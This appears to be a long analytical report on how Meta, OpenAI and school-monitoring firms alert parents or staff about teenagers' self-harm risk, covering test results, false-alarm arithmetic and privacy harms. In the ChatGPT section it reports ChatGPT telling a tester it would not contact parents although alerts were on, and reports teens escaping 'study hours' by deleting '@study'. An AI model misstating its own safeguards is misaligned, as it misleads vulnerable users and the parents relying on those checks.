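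Meta had promised similar alerts for conversations with its AI, and launched them in July 2026 in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. It plans to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. According to Meta (2026), a person reviews every flagged conversation before the company alerts the parent. If the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert anyway.

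Meta accepts that some parents will get an alert when nothing is wrong. That is defensible when the alternative may be missing a suicidal child, but Meta warned in its February announcement that too many unnecessary notifications would make them less useful.

Human review should improve precision, the share of alerts that concern a real danger, because reviewers can discard false alarms such as a quotation from *Romeo and Juliet*. Reviewers cannot catch conversations that the software fails to flag, so sensitivity, the share of real dangers that lead to an alert, still depends on the software. Meta's announcement gives no figures for precision or sensitivity and sets no time limit for the review.

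Meta had extended the search alerts to Facebook by the end of October, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026). The company is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager talking to Meta AI appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

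Like the topic report, the alerts reach only parents who have set up supervision. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it did not say how many there are. In an August 2026 agreement with US state attorneys general, Meta promised to encourage more parents to set up the tools and to give them "new controls and insights". OpenAI likewise sends its ChatGPT alerts only to parents with linked accounts.

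The alerts also cover only suicide and self-harm, and Lena does not mention wanting to hurt herself in either of her worrying prompts. Unless a reviewer read her question about the pills as a sign of self-harm, her mother would get no alert that week and would see only the three topics.

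## ChatGPT: no transcripts, only safety alerts

In an ordinary week, OpenAI shows parents less than Character.AI or Meta does. If Lena's mother links her ChatGPT account to Lena's, she gets no count of minutes or list of topics. She can change some of Lena's settings, and OpenAI may send her a message if it believes Lena is in serious danger. This protects Lena's privacy better than a weekly report would, but her mother relies entirely on OpenAI to send that message when it should.

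### What a linked parent can control

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with study features and tighter limits on content. It switches on within ChatGPT when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18, whether or not a parent is involved. The parental controls, which date from September 2025, require the parent and teenager to link their accounts. Either one sends an invitation by email or phone number, and the other accepts it.

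A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Lena's parents would therefore have to choose which of them receives the alerts. The linked parent can turn off voice conversations, image generation, stored memories and a health feature, and can set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT does not work. Lena can see these settings but cannot change them. Her mother can also stop OpenAI from using Lena's conversations to improve its models. This use is now on by default, although an earlier help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off.

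Quiet hours starting at 22:00 would have prevented Lena's conversation at 22:50 on Tuesday, unless she knew to change the time zone on her phone, a workaround that Common Sense Media describes. "Study hours" are easier to escape. New chats during these hours start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can delete "@study" from a message and get ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment the testers gave it. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had meant study hours to be flexible and had never intended a lock, but a parent who set them might have expected one.

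None of the settings lets a parent read a conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not give a parent the transcript even after an alert. Either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. If Lena does so, her mother is notified but loses control of the settings and receives no further alerts. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies Lena as 18 or older. ChatGPT notifies both of them, and her mother can restore the link only if Lena accepts a new invitation.

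### From a message to an alert

If software flags something Lena has written and a trained reviewer sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts her mother by email, text message or phone notification. The company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

OpenAI began with self-harm and has since added two other dangers.

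| Danger | When alerts began | What leads to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | September 2025 | Reviewers identify a serious concern |
| Violence | July 2026 | OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence |
| Disordered eating | Announced in August 2026, working from 10 September | Reviewers identify behaviour that could signal a health concern |

Unlike the other alerts, the violence alert reports something OpenAI has already done, which is to close the child's account for breaking its rules on violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes a first message about an "important update" to the account, and the parent has to click through to learn of the closure. OpenAI had faced criticism for banning the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling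 the authorities. It does not want the new alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. When reviewers see an imminent threat of serious harm to someone else, OpenAI may also refer the case to the police.

An alert names the type of concern and may give details of support services, but it doesn't include the conversation. The two alerts that Common Sense Media's testers received after the August launch also didn't say when the conversation took place. A parent who reads such an alert can't tell whether the child wrote something alarming an hour ago or the previous day, or whether the child was asking about a friend.

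OpenAI advises parents to check on the teenager, ask about immediate safety and listen without judgement. Lena's mother should do that whatever the message contains, so she can manage without the transcript. Leaving out the time is harder to defend, because the time would reveal almost nothing about what Lena wrote and could help her mother decide whether to call an ambulance. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to include the time and more detail about the conversation.

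### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media tested how much it takes to trigger an alert. Its testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, registered them to teenagers, and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They divided the accounts equally among four fictional girls aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. Each girl had a backstory, and the testers had instructions for revealing more as the conversation went on.

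The conversations ran for fixed lengths, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the characters. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but none led to an alert.

The testers did receive four alerts during their broader study of ChatGPT's answers about mental health. Over several weeks, they sent prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had judged in advance which of these prompts warranted a crisis resource.

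| | New accounts | Account used before the August launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers sent | Conversations of up to an hour | 990 prompts | 450 prompts |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Time to alert | None arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

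Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how severe a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then confides in it for the first time would be no better protected than the new accounts were.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. The accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in other ways too. They were paid, had been linked for longer, and had been used to send hundreds of prompts, which gave the software many more chances to flag something. Four alerts are too few to tell which explanation is right. The testers also can't tell from a missing alert whether the software overlooked the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided that it did not justify an alert, perhaps because it looked scripted.

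All 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource came from two accounts, and a parent who has just received an alert does not need another one for every message. The four alerts therefore don't show that the system catches only half a percent of dangers. Both imaginary parents were eventually warned, one of them after three hours. But neither of the alerts sent after the launch was followed by a reminder, although the testers continued to write about the same subjects. A parent who had talked to the child after the first alert and thought the crisis was over would not have learned that it was continuing.

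### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity. A spokesperson asked what would happen if OpenAI connected a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". The delay occurs only when the accounts are first linked and does not affect later alerts.

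This objection is serious because a conversation held in the first hour after linking could not have produced an alert. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who leads its Youth AI Safety Institute, told NPR that "several" had passed the initial period without producing an alert (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Fowler, writing for the same institute, described failures "well beyond that window" (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

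The result would be much stronger if "several" meant ten accounts rather than three. Common Sense Media could settle part of the dispute by publishing how long each account had been linked, how long the conversation lasted and which character the tester played. It should also date the eating-disorder conversations, since any held before 10 September came too early for an eating-disorder alert. For now, the test gives good reason to doubt that OpenAI reliably catches a first disclosure, but it cannot show how often the company misses one.

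The delay is a problem for parents. OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after the testers had shared their findings, so until then families couldn't know that alerts might not work yet even though the accounts appeared linked. Most teenagers won't be in danger during those few hours, but some parents will set up the controls the same evening they become worried, so ChatGPT should notify them when the alerts start working.

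The study's other limits matter less for the alerts. The testers used accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News noted, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as a rival's attack. The group also campaigns for stronger protection of children online and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work.

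### Teenagers whom no alert can reach

The alerts miss teenagers without a linked parent. They also miss teenagers who registered as adults, unless OpenAI's software detects their real age and a parent then links the account. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some additional protections in the meantime.

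For these teenagers, the chatbot's reply may be the only safeguard. Common Sense Media's clinicians judged many of the replies sound, and the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% before the August launch to 94% after it. The share that referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI disputes that crisis support has weakened and says its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Advice to talk to an adult is useful, but unlike an alert, it leaves the decision to the teenager, who may have good or very bad reasons for keeping quiet.

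Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thinks parents will overlook these gaps. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), he says that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". OpenAI is more cautious on its help page, where it warns that the alerts "may not identify every concern". A parent who relies on the announcements could take a month without alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

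### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Even if OpenAI fixed every fault the testers found, its software, though accurate, would still produce mostly false alarms when the danger it looks for is rare.

The figures in this example are invented. One million teenagers have linked accounts, and 1,000 of them are in acute danger in a given week. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 teenagers who are not in acute danger, which adds 9,990 false alarms.

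If OpenAI sent an alert for every flag, 10,890 parents would receive one. Only 900 of the alerts would concern a real danger, a precision of about 8%. The other 9,990 parents would get a frightening message about a child who was not in acute danger.

The software in this example is unlikely to be wrong about any one teenager. It produces so many false alarms because 999 teenagers are out of danger for every one in danger, and even 1% of such a large group is a lot of people. If 10,000 of the million were in danger, the same software would have a precision of about 48%.

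Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose they reject 95% of them but also wrongly reject 10% of the true ones.

| | Software alone | Software and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts sent | 900 | 810 |
| False alerts sent | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 62% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% |
| Teenagers in danger whose parents hear nothing | 100 | 190 |

With review, most parents who get an alert have a child in danger. But 90 more teenagers go without help because a reviewer misjudged their conversations. OpenAI could tell reviewers to send an alert whenever they are unsure, which would get help to some of the 90 but also send more false alarms.

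Like Meta, OpenAI would rather send some false alarms than stay silent. This does more harm when false alarms are common, and it affects teenagers as well as parents, because teenagers who have been questioned over a song lyric may stop confiding in anyone. Schools that scan pupils' writing have the same problem.

Precision matters more when an alert contains little information. If Lena's mother could read the sentence that caused the alert, she might recognise it as a line from the school play. Without it, she can't tell whether the alarm is false except by asking Lena, who may deny a real problem. Because OpenAI keeps the conversation private, it has to filter out more of the false alarms itself before it sends anything.

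### The figures OpenAI has not published

Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented numbers with real ones. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. In October, Common Sense Media reported that OpenAI had still published no safety data for individual features. OpenAI has added evaluations for users under 18 to the technical reports on its models, but these measure how well the models respond to sensitive prompts, not whether a parent gets an alert.

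To judge the alerts, parents would need to know at least the precision, the sensitivity and the typical time from a message to an alert. The number of conversations that reviewers read, and the share they reject, would show how many the software flags by mistake.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because OpenAI could ask parents afterwards whether an alert was justified, although some parents would not know. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because the company does not learn about most of the dangers it misses. Clinicians could read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this would expose the private messages of many teenagers who had given no cause for concern. Scripted test accounts avoid this problem, which is a good reason for OpenAI to let outside researchers run them with the links properly activated.

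### What human review costs

In the invented example, the reviewers have 10,890 conversations to read each week. At ten minutes each, that takes 1,815 hours, or about 45 people working full time. They would also need to cover nights and weekends, because a teenager in trouble at night cannot wait until morning for help.

Each review also takes time. Less than an hour is a reasonable target for signs of an eating disorder that has developed over months, but it may be too slow for a teenager who is about to act. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure, though it accepted that a product as large as ChatGPT might work differently. One option would be to alert the parent immediately in the most explicit cases and have a reviewer send a correction if necessary, but false alarms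 would then badly frighten some families.

The other drawback is the loss of privacy. Of the 10,890 conversations in the example, 9,990 belong to teenagers who are not in acute danger. Lena may have chosen ChatGPT because no one she knows would read what she wrote, but a stranger reads it. She might mind this less than her mother reading it, since she will never meet the reviewer, or she might mind it more, since she didn't choose him and can't ask what he thought of her.

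OpenAI could make human review less intrusive by hiding users' names from reviewers until they decide to send an alert, and by showing them only the flagged passage at first. Reviewers would sometimes need to read the rest of the conversation to judge whether the passage is part of a short story or a real plan. Human review is still worth having because the software would send many false alarms without it.

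### One severe statement or a pattern over time

An alert can follow a single severe message or a series of less severe ones. Common Sense Media's test suggests that OpenAI gives such a series considerable weight, but the company has not confirmed this. OpenAI has described work on recognising "patterns of potentially harmful intent both within and across conversations", but that work concerns how ChatGPT replies rather than when it sends alerts.

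Waiting for a pattern reduces the share of alerts that are false. In the invented example, suppose OpenAI sent an alert only after the software had flagged a teenager on two separate occasions, with the same error rates each time. If the two flags were independent, the software would wrongly flag twice only 1% of 1% of the teenagers out of danger, or about 100 of them. It would flag twice 81% of those in danger, or 810. The precision would be about 89%, even without human review.

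Real flags are not independent. A teenager who writes horror stories will trigger the software every week, so a second flag adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. More seriously, a teenager in danger may not write a second message. Someone who describes a plan to end their life tonight has given enough reason to act, even if no earlier conversation was flagged.

The rule should therefore depend on the danger. An explicit statement of suicidal intent should go to a reviewer at once, whatever the account's history. Disordered eating usually develops more slowly, so an alert would probably be an overreaction if Lena mentions skipping lunch once. But if she asks how to manage hunger at school every few days for three weeks, her mother should know, even though no single message would look alarming.

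Software that looks for patterns has to keep what a teenager wrote earlier, which creates another record of her worst moments. She may also be able to disrupt the detection by taking back what she wrote. When a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory. Common Sense Media does not establish whether taking back a disclosure affects the alerts. It should not, because a frightened teenager might well take back one that was true.

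### Whether to tell the teenager first

OpenAI's published steps for alerts about teenagers do not include telling the teenager before notifying a parent. Adults who nominate someone through a separate feature, Trusted Contact, do get a warning that OpenAI may notify that person, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

A warning would let Lena talk to her mother first. It would also let her object for a reason the software could not detect, such as an abusive father like the one in Common Sense Media's test. A reviewer who read her objection could look for another way to get help. But OpenAI would have few alternatives, because each teenager can link to only one parent. When it launched the controls, the company was still working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it could not reach a parent.

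The argument against a warning is that it might make a crisis worse. A teenager who fears her parents' reaction may panic, hide what she is doing or act sooner. She could also unlink the accounts, which stops the alerts. OpenAI could address this by sending any alert already under review even if she unlinks, and her mother would at least learn from the unlinking notice that something had changed.

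Lena should know from the day she links her account that OpenAI may alert her mother to a serious danger, and that a stranger may read the conversation first. Before sending an alert, OpenAI should normally tell Lena and suggest how to start talking about it at home. A reviewer should be able to skip the warning if it seems likely to increase the danger.

ChatGPT also has to be truthful about the alerts. On 17 September 2026, it told a tester that it would not contact parents, although the tester's account was linked to a parent and the alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed that might disclose more, and if an alert followed, she would have reason to distrust the next offer of help. If no alert followed, her parents would be relying on a safeguard that had failed.

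## School software that reports pupils' writing to adults

American schools were sending automated alerts about young people years before chatbot companies did. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma, for example, has used monitoring software from the company Gaggle since 2016. Companies that make this software publish little about its accuracy, but journalists have used public records requests to learn what happened after some of the alerts.

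Most American pupils go to a school that uses such software. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored students' online activity. Only 50% of parents said so, and another 25% were unsure. Of the teachers at monitored schools, 39% said monitoring continued outside school hours, and 29% said it covered students' own devices. The figures come from national surveys of about 800 teachers, 1,000 parents and 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12.

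### From the school laptop to an adult's phone

Suppose Lena uses a laptop from a school that pays for Gaggle. The software scans what she writes and searches for day and night, including when she signs in to her school account on her own computer. When it detects a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, the company alerts the school, or phones the school in an emergency. If nobody at the school answers, the company may ask the police to check on her.

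*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how schools handle alerts from Gaggle, which about 1,500 school districts use to monitor some six million pupils. The alerts go to school staff, who decide whether to tell the parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, received three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases.

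GoGuardian's Beacon alerts staff chosen by the school, and GoGuardian (2021) offered round-the-clock human review as an optional extra. Lightspeed told Teen Vogue that it combines AI with trained human specialists. Bark sends alerts to parents as well as schools, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, an analysis of 14 companies' websites, found that only six reported having a human review team.

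The software now covers chatbots too. GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon would monitor AI chats, and Gaggle had already flagged role-play sessions with chatbots in Vancouver. Lena's school could therefore receive a flagged excerpt from her conversation with ChatGPT, although OpenAI would refuse to show her mother any of the conversation.

### What the alerts turned out to be

The clearest figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school also called in students from a photography class over suspected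 nudity in their photographs. Gaggle had already deleted the photographs from their accounts, so the students had to use their own copies to show the software was wrong.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, around 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false alarms |
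| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 received by the school safety programme | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

The precision in Lawrence was a little over one-third, even though Gaggle uses human reviewers. This is worse than the 62% in the invented ChatGPT example, but the two are not equivalent, because Gaggle looks for many kinds of problem, some of them minor. Staff may also have dismissed a few real dangers after a pupil denied them. Gaggle was still an improvement on the district's older keyword filter, which made 546,572 detections after Gaggle's launch. An official told the Lawrence Journal-World that a large majority of these were false because the filter could not take account of context.

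Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, but its safety programme received fewer alerts in four years than Lawrence, Kansas, did in ten months. Pupils in Lawrence are unlikely to be in that much more danger. Polk County's programme may have received only the most serious alerts, or the districts may have chosen different settings. Either way, the number of alerts is a poor measure of how many pupils need help.

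None of these figures measures sensitivity. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group cited by Education Week (2021), said it was unclear whether such systems could find a high percentage of at-risk pupils without raising many false alarms. The Vancouver counsellor thought Gaggle was good at catching signs of suicide and self-harm, but added that pupils get round it once they know it flags them.

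The alerts also create a store of pupils' private writing. When reporters asked the Vancouver school district for records about the software, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. Anyone with the links could read them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phone at night can respond quickly.

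### The schools' case

Administrators in Lawrence acknowledge false alarms but say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Vancouver's counsellors value the alerts because families often don't know that their child is struggling. One counsellor said that even a minor alert gave her a reason to meet a pupil she did not know.

The best documented case of the software helping a pupil is unusual because the pupil triggered the alerts deliberately. A middle school pupil in the Highline district near Seattle, who was possibly being trafficked, typed messages knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent told Bryan and Lurye that this was the pupil's way of asking for help. It worked because the pupil knew about the monitoring. At a school in Durham, North Carolina, by contrast, a teacher promised a pupil that an assignment about mental health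 would be confidential, but Gaggle reported what the pupil wrote. A classmate said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known that the school was trying out the software.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that a school computer is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, since the school may be liable if it misses a threat. This argument is reasonable for a device that pupils use only for schoolwork, but weaker when the school's laptop is a pupil's only computer or when the monitoring extends to a pupil's own computer. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped using her school laptop even to look up questions about her period, because she feared being called to the office.

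### Nobody has shown that the alerts prevent deaths

No independent study has shown that these alerts reduce deaths or self-harm. RAND, a research institute, reviewed AI monitoring for suicide risk in 2023 and found "scant evidence" of benefits or harms. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention at schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one additional counsellor.

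The most encouraging result since then comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and a difference remained after adjusting for population and region.

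The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how the rate changed in one group with how it changed in the other. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the counties, but not of anything else that changed in the Beacon counties at the same time. A district worried enough to buy Beacon may also have hired counsellors or trained its teachers. The size of the result is another reason for caution, because some young people in a Beacon county will have attended schools without it. For Beacon to explain the whole difference, it would have had to cut deaths among pupils at the schools that used it by more than 26.4%. The study itself warns that it supports only limited conclusions about cause, but GoGuardian cites it as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

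The companies' own counts are much weaker evidence. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in one year. Education Week reported that this figure came from schools' reports, flagged writing that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Counting every plan as a life saved assumes that each of those pupils would otherwise have died, but far more young people plan or attempt suicide than die by it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar criticism of Gaggle's later claim of 5,790 lives saved, pointing out that the company devised the measure itself.

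GoGuardian also cites Neosho, a Missouri district that once had a very high suicide rate and then went four years without a death. Suicides are so rare in a single district that this can happen by chance. A district with 5,000 pupils and an annual suicide rate of 5 per 100,000 would average one death every four years, and would have none in about 37% of four-year periods even if its software had no effect.

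Perhaps the alerts save lives and no one has yet managed to measure the effect. A fairer test would introduce the software at some schools a year before others, in random order, and compare hospital records of self-harm as well as deaths.

### When the wrong adult learns

An accurate alert can still do harm if it reveals to an adult something the pupil had good reason to hide. In Durham, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using the software in 2023. In Vancouver, the screenshots potentially revealed to school staff that at least six pupils were gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender identity.

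Older surveys suggest that these were not isolated cases. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 13% of students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Among LGBTQ+ students the figure was 29%, according to a companion brief. Several students may have had the same classmate in mind, so these percentages do not show how many pupils were outed. Laird and colleagues found in 2025 that outing remained a significant problem but had not become more common since the previous school year.

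Some companies made this more likely by having their software flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as risk factors (The Regulatory Review, *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software*, 2022). Removing those words from the list would not have protected the pupil in Durham, because that alert was about self-harm.

Suppose Lena writes in a school document that she has hurt herself, that she is in love with a girl in her class and that her parents must never find out. An alert about the self-harm would be justified, but if the school forwards a screenshot of the document, her parents will learn both secrets. If a counsellor phones them instead and mentions only the self-harm, her feelings for the girl might stay private, unless her parents ask what she wrote.

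Violent parents pose a greater danger, and their victims may be the hardest to identify. The Associated Press investigations include no confirmed case in which a school alert led a parent to hurt a child, but such a case could easily stay hidden because the parent would have no reason to report it and the child might be afraid to.

Most parents probably respond better than that. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 parents who had received an alert from MMGuardian, a phone app that notifies parents directly. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. Many told the child that they loved them, 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and punishment was among the least common responses. But these parents had paid for the app and were describing their own behaviour, and a parent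 who had reacted violently would be unlikely to take part or to admit it. The study also excluded parents who read the alert and felt no concern, so it shows little about what follows a false alarm.

Alerts can also lead to arrest. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, in a chat linked to her school email, which Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Patterson said that the school had misused a product meant to catch problems before they reach the police. But a company cannot control where an alert goes once the school has it, and Tennessee had just passed a law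 requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported immediately.

In the 2022 CDT survey, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contacting students. Among teachers at schools that monitored outside school hours, 37% said alerts during those hours went directly to the police. CDT (2024) found that fewer teachers and students were reporting police referrals, although students and parents had become less comfortable with the monitoring.

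### Choosing who hears first

One safeguard is to let pupils name the adult who receives alerts about them. Lena might choose her aunt or a teacher she trusts. This would protect her from parents she fears, and she could make the choice calmly, before any crisis. But a controlling boyfriend could insist that she name him, and some pupils have no safe adult to name. Her parents would usually have to find out eventually, because young people often depend on parents to find treatment, drive them there and pay for it, as Burke and colleagues note.

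A chatbot can also ask the pupil what is wrong before it alerts anyone. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, asks pupils to confirm that they are at risk and lets them choose a reason, including "worried about someone hurting me". According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, school staff receive an email and a text message if the pupil confirms a severe problem. If the pupil denies it, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. A pupil with a violent father can therefore report him without the alert going to him first. However, 24 hours may be too long for a pupil who is in immediate danger but denies it.

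A clinician could instead be the first contact for every serious flag. Unlike a reviewer who sees only a screenshot, a school psychologist could talk to Lena, ask whether it is safe to tell her parents and help her to tell them herself. However, schools are short of mental health staff, which RAND's researchers, writing in Time, gave as one reason schools bought the software. Few schools could offer this at midnight. A crisis line could cover the night, and AJMC (2026) reports that people who contact one often have fewer suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards. But those people chose to make contact, and a pupil might react differently to an unexpected call from a stranger. The national 988 line has also ended its specialised service for LGBTQ+ youth, who accounted for about 10% of its contacts.

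The wording of the alert can also protect pupils. A message could ask Lena's parents to check on her today without saying why. That keeps her secrets, but it may sound too mild to make them leave work, and anxious parents may search her phone to find out what it means. A better message would tell them that she may have hurt herself, so that they can stay with her and get help, but leave out the reasons, including whom she loves. Careful wording would not protect a child whose parent becomes violent on hearing from the school.

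For most pupils, it is probably safest for a counsellor or clinician to speak to the pupil first and then tell the parents about the danger. If the pupil gives a reason to fear the parents, the school should turn to another relative or child protection services instead. Staff will sometimes believe a frightened child who says everything is fine at home, and they will sometimes delay telling good parents. They should call the police only when someone's life is in immediate danger and no one else can get there in time. However, in states with laws like Tennessee's, a school may have to report a threat even if the counsellor is sure it was a joke.

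## What families want shown, and what monitoring does to them

When researchers show parents a conversation between a child and a chatbot, most want an alert if something looks wrong, and many also want to read the transcript. Few researchers have asked teenagers what they would accept. But psychologists have studied for decades how parents learn about their children's lives, and their findings give some reason to doubt that parents would know more if they read more of these conversations.

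### What parents ask for

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They used a language model to write exchanges in which a child asks one question and a chatbot replies once. They kept 12 that seemed realistic and harmless at first glance but worried some parents. In one, a child asks, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" In others, a child wants to get around the school's firewall or write a cruel joke about someone at school.

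The parents then described what they would want to know. Some wanted more than one thing.

| What the parent wanted | Parents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| An alert when something concerning comes up | 20 |
| The full transcript, to read afterwards | 13 |
| A summary afterwards | 8 |
| To be there while the child uses the chatbot | 1 |
| To check in from time to time during use | 1 |

Parents of younger children asked for the transcript more often, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. Each parent's wishes changed little between scenarios, although the subjects ranged from a forgotten stove to a request for nude pictures. One parent expected to monitor a younger son differently because of his personality. Parents may therefore do better to choose a level of access for each child, and change it as the child grows, than to set a separate rule for every subject.

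In many interviews, the child's question alarmed parents more than the chatbot's reply did. Twenty parents thought a question might reveal harmful intentions. One wanted to read the whole exchange because it would show more about "where my child is coming from". These parents wanted to know what was on their child's mind, which a company can't tell them by testing its product more thoroughly.

Some of the parents' other suggestions don't require a report. Fourteen wanted the chatbot to ask what the child meant, and ten wanted it to refer the child to a parent or to the family's rules. If the chatbot had urged Lena to talk to her mother about the skipped lunches, her mother might have heard about them from Lena.

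These interviews probably overstate how many alerts parents would welcome. The researchers had chosen scenarios that worried people, and no parent had to deal with the alerts they asked for. An alert for "certain trigger words," for example, could make a parent leave work early several times because of song lyrics. Driscoll and colleagues recommend less access than many of the parents wanted. They would keep conversations private by default, require a parent to give a purpose and a time limit for seeing more, and tell the child about any change.

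### Parents look at events, experts at patterns

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) picked eight excerpts from 253 chats with Character.AI's characters, donated by 11 young people aged 13 to 21. In the main study, they gave four excerpts each to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, and interviewed them for two to three hours.

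The parents tended to judge a conversation by its most worrying moment. They often rated a whole exchange as high risk because of a single mention of suicide or a character who flirted. The experts wanted to know how often a subject came up, how long the teenager stayed on it and whether it was getting worse. OpenAI faces the same choice when it decides whether one message or a series should lead to an alert.

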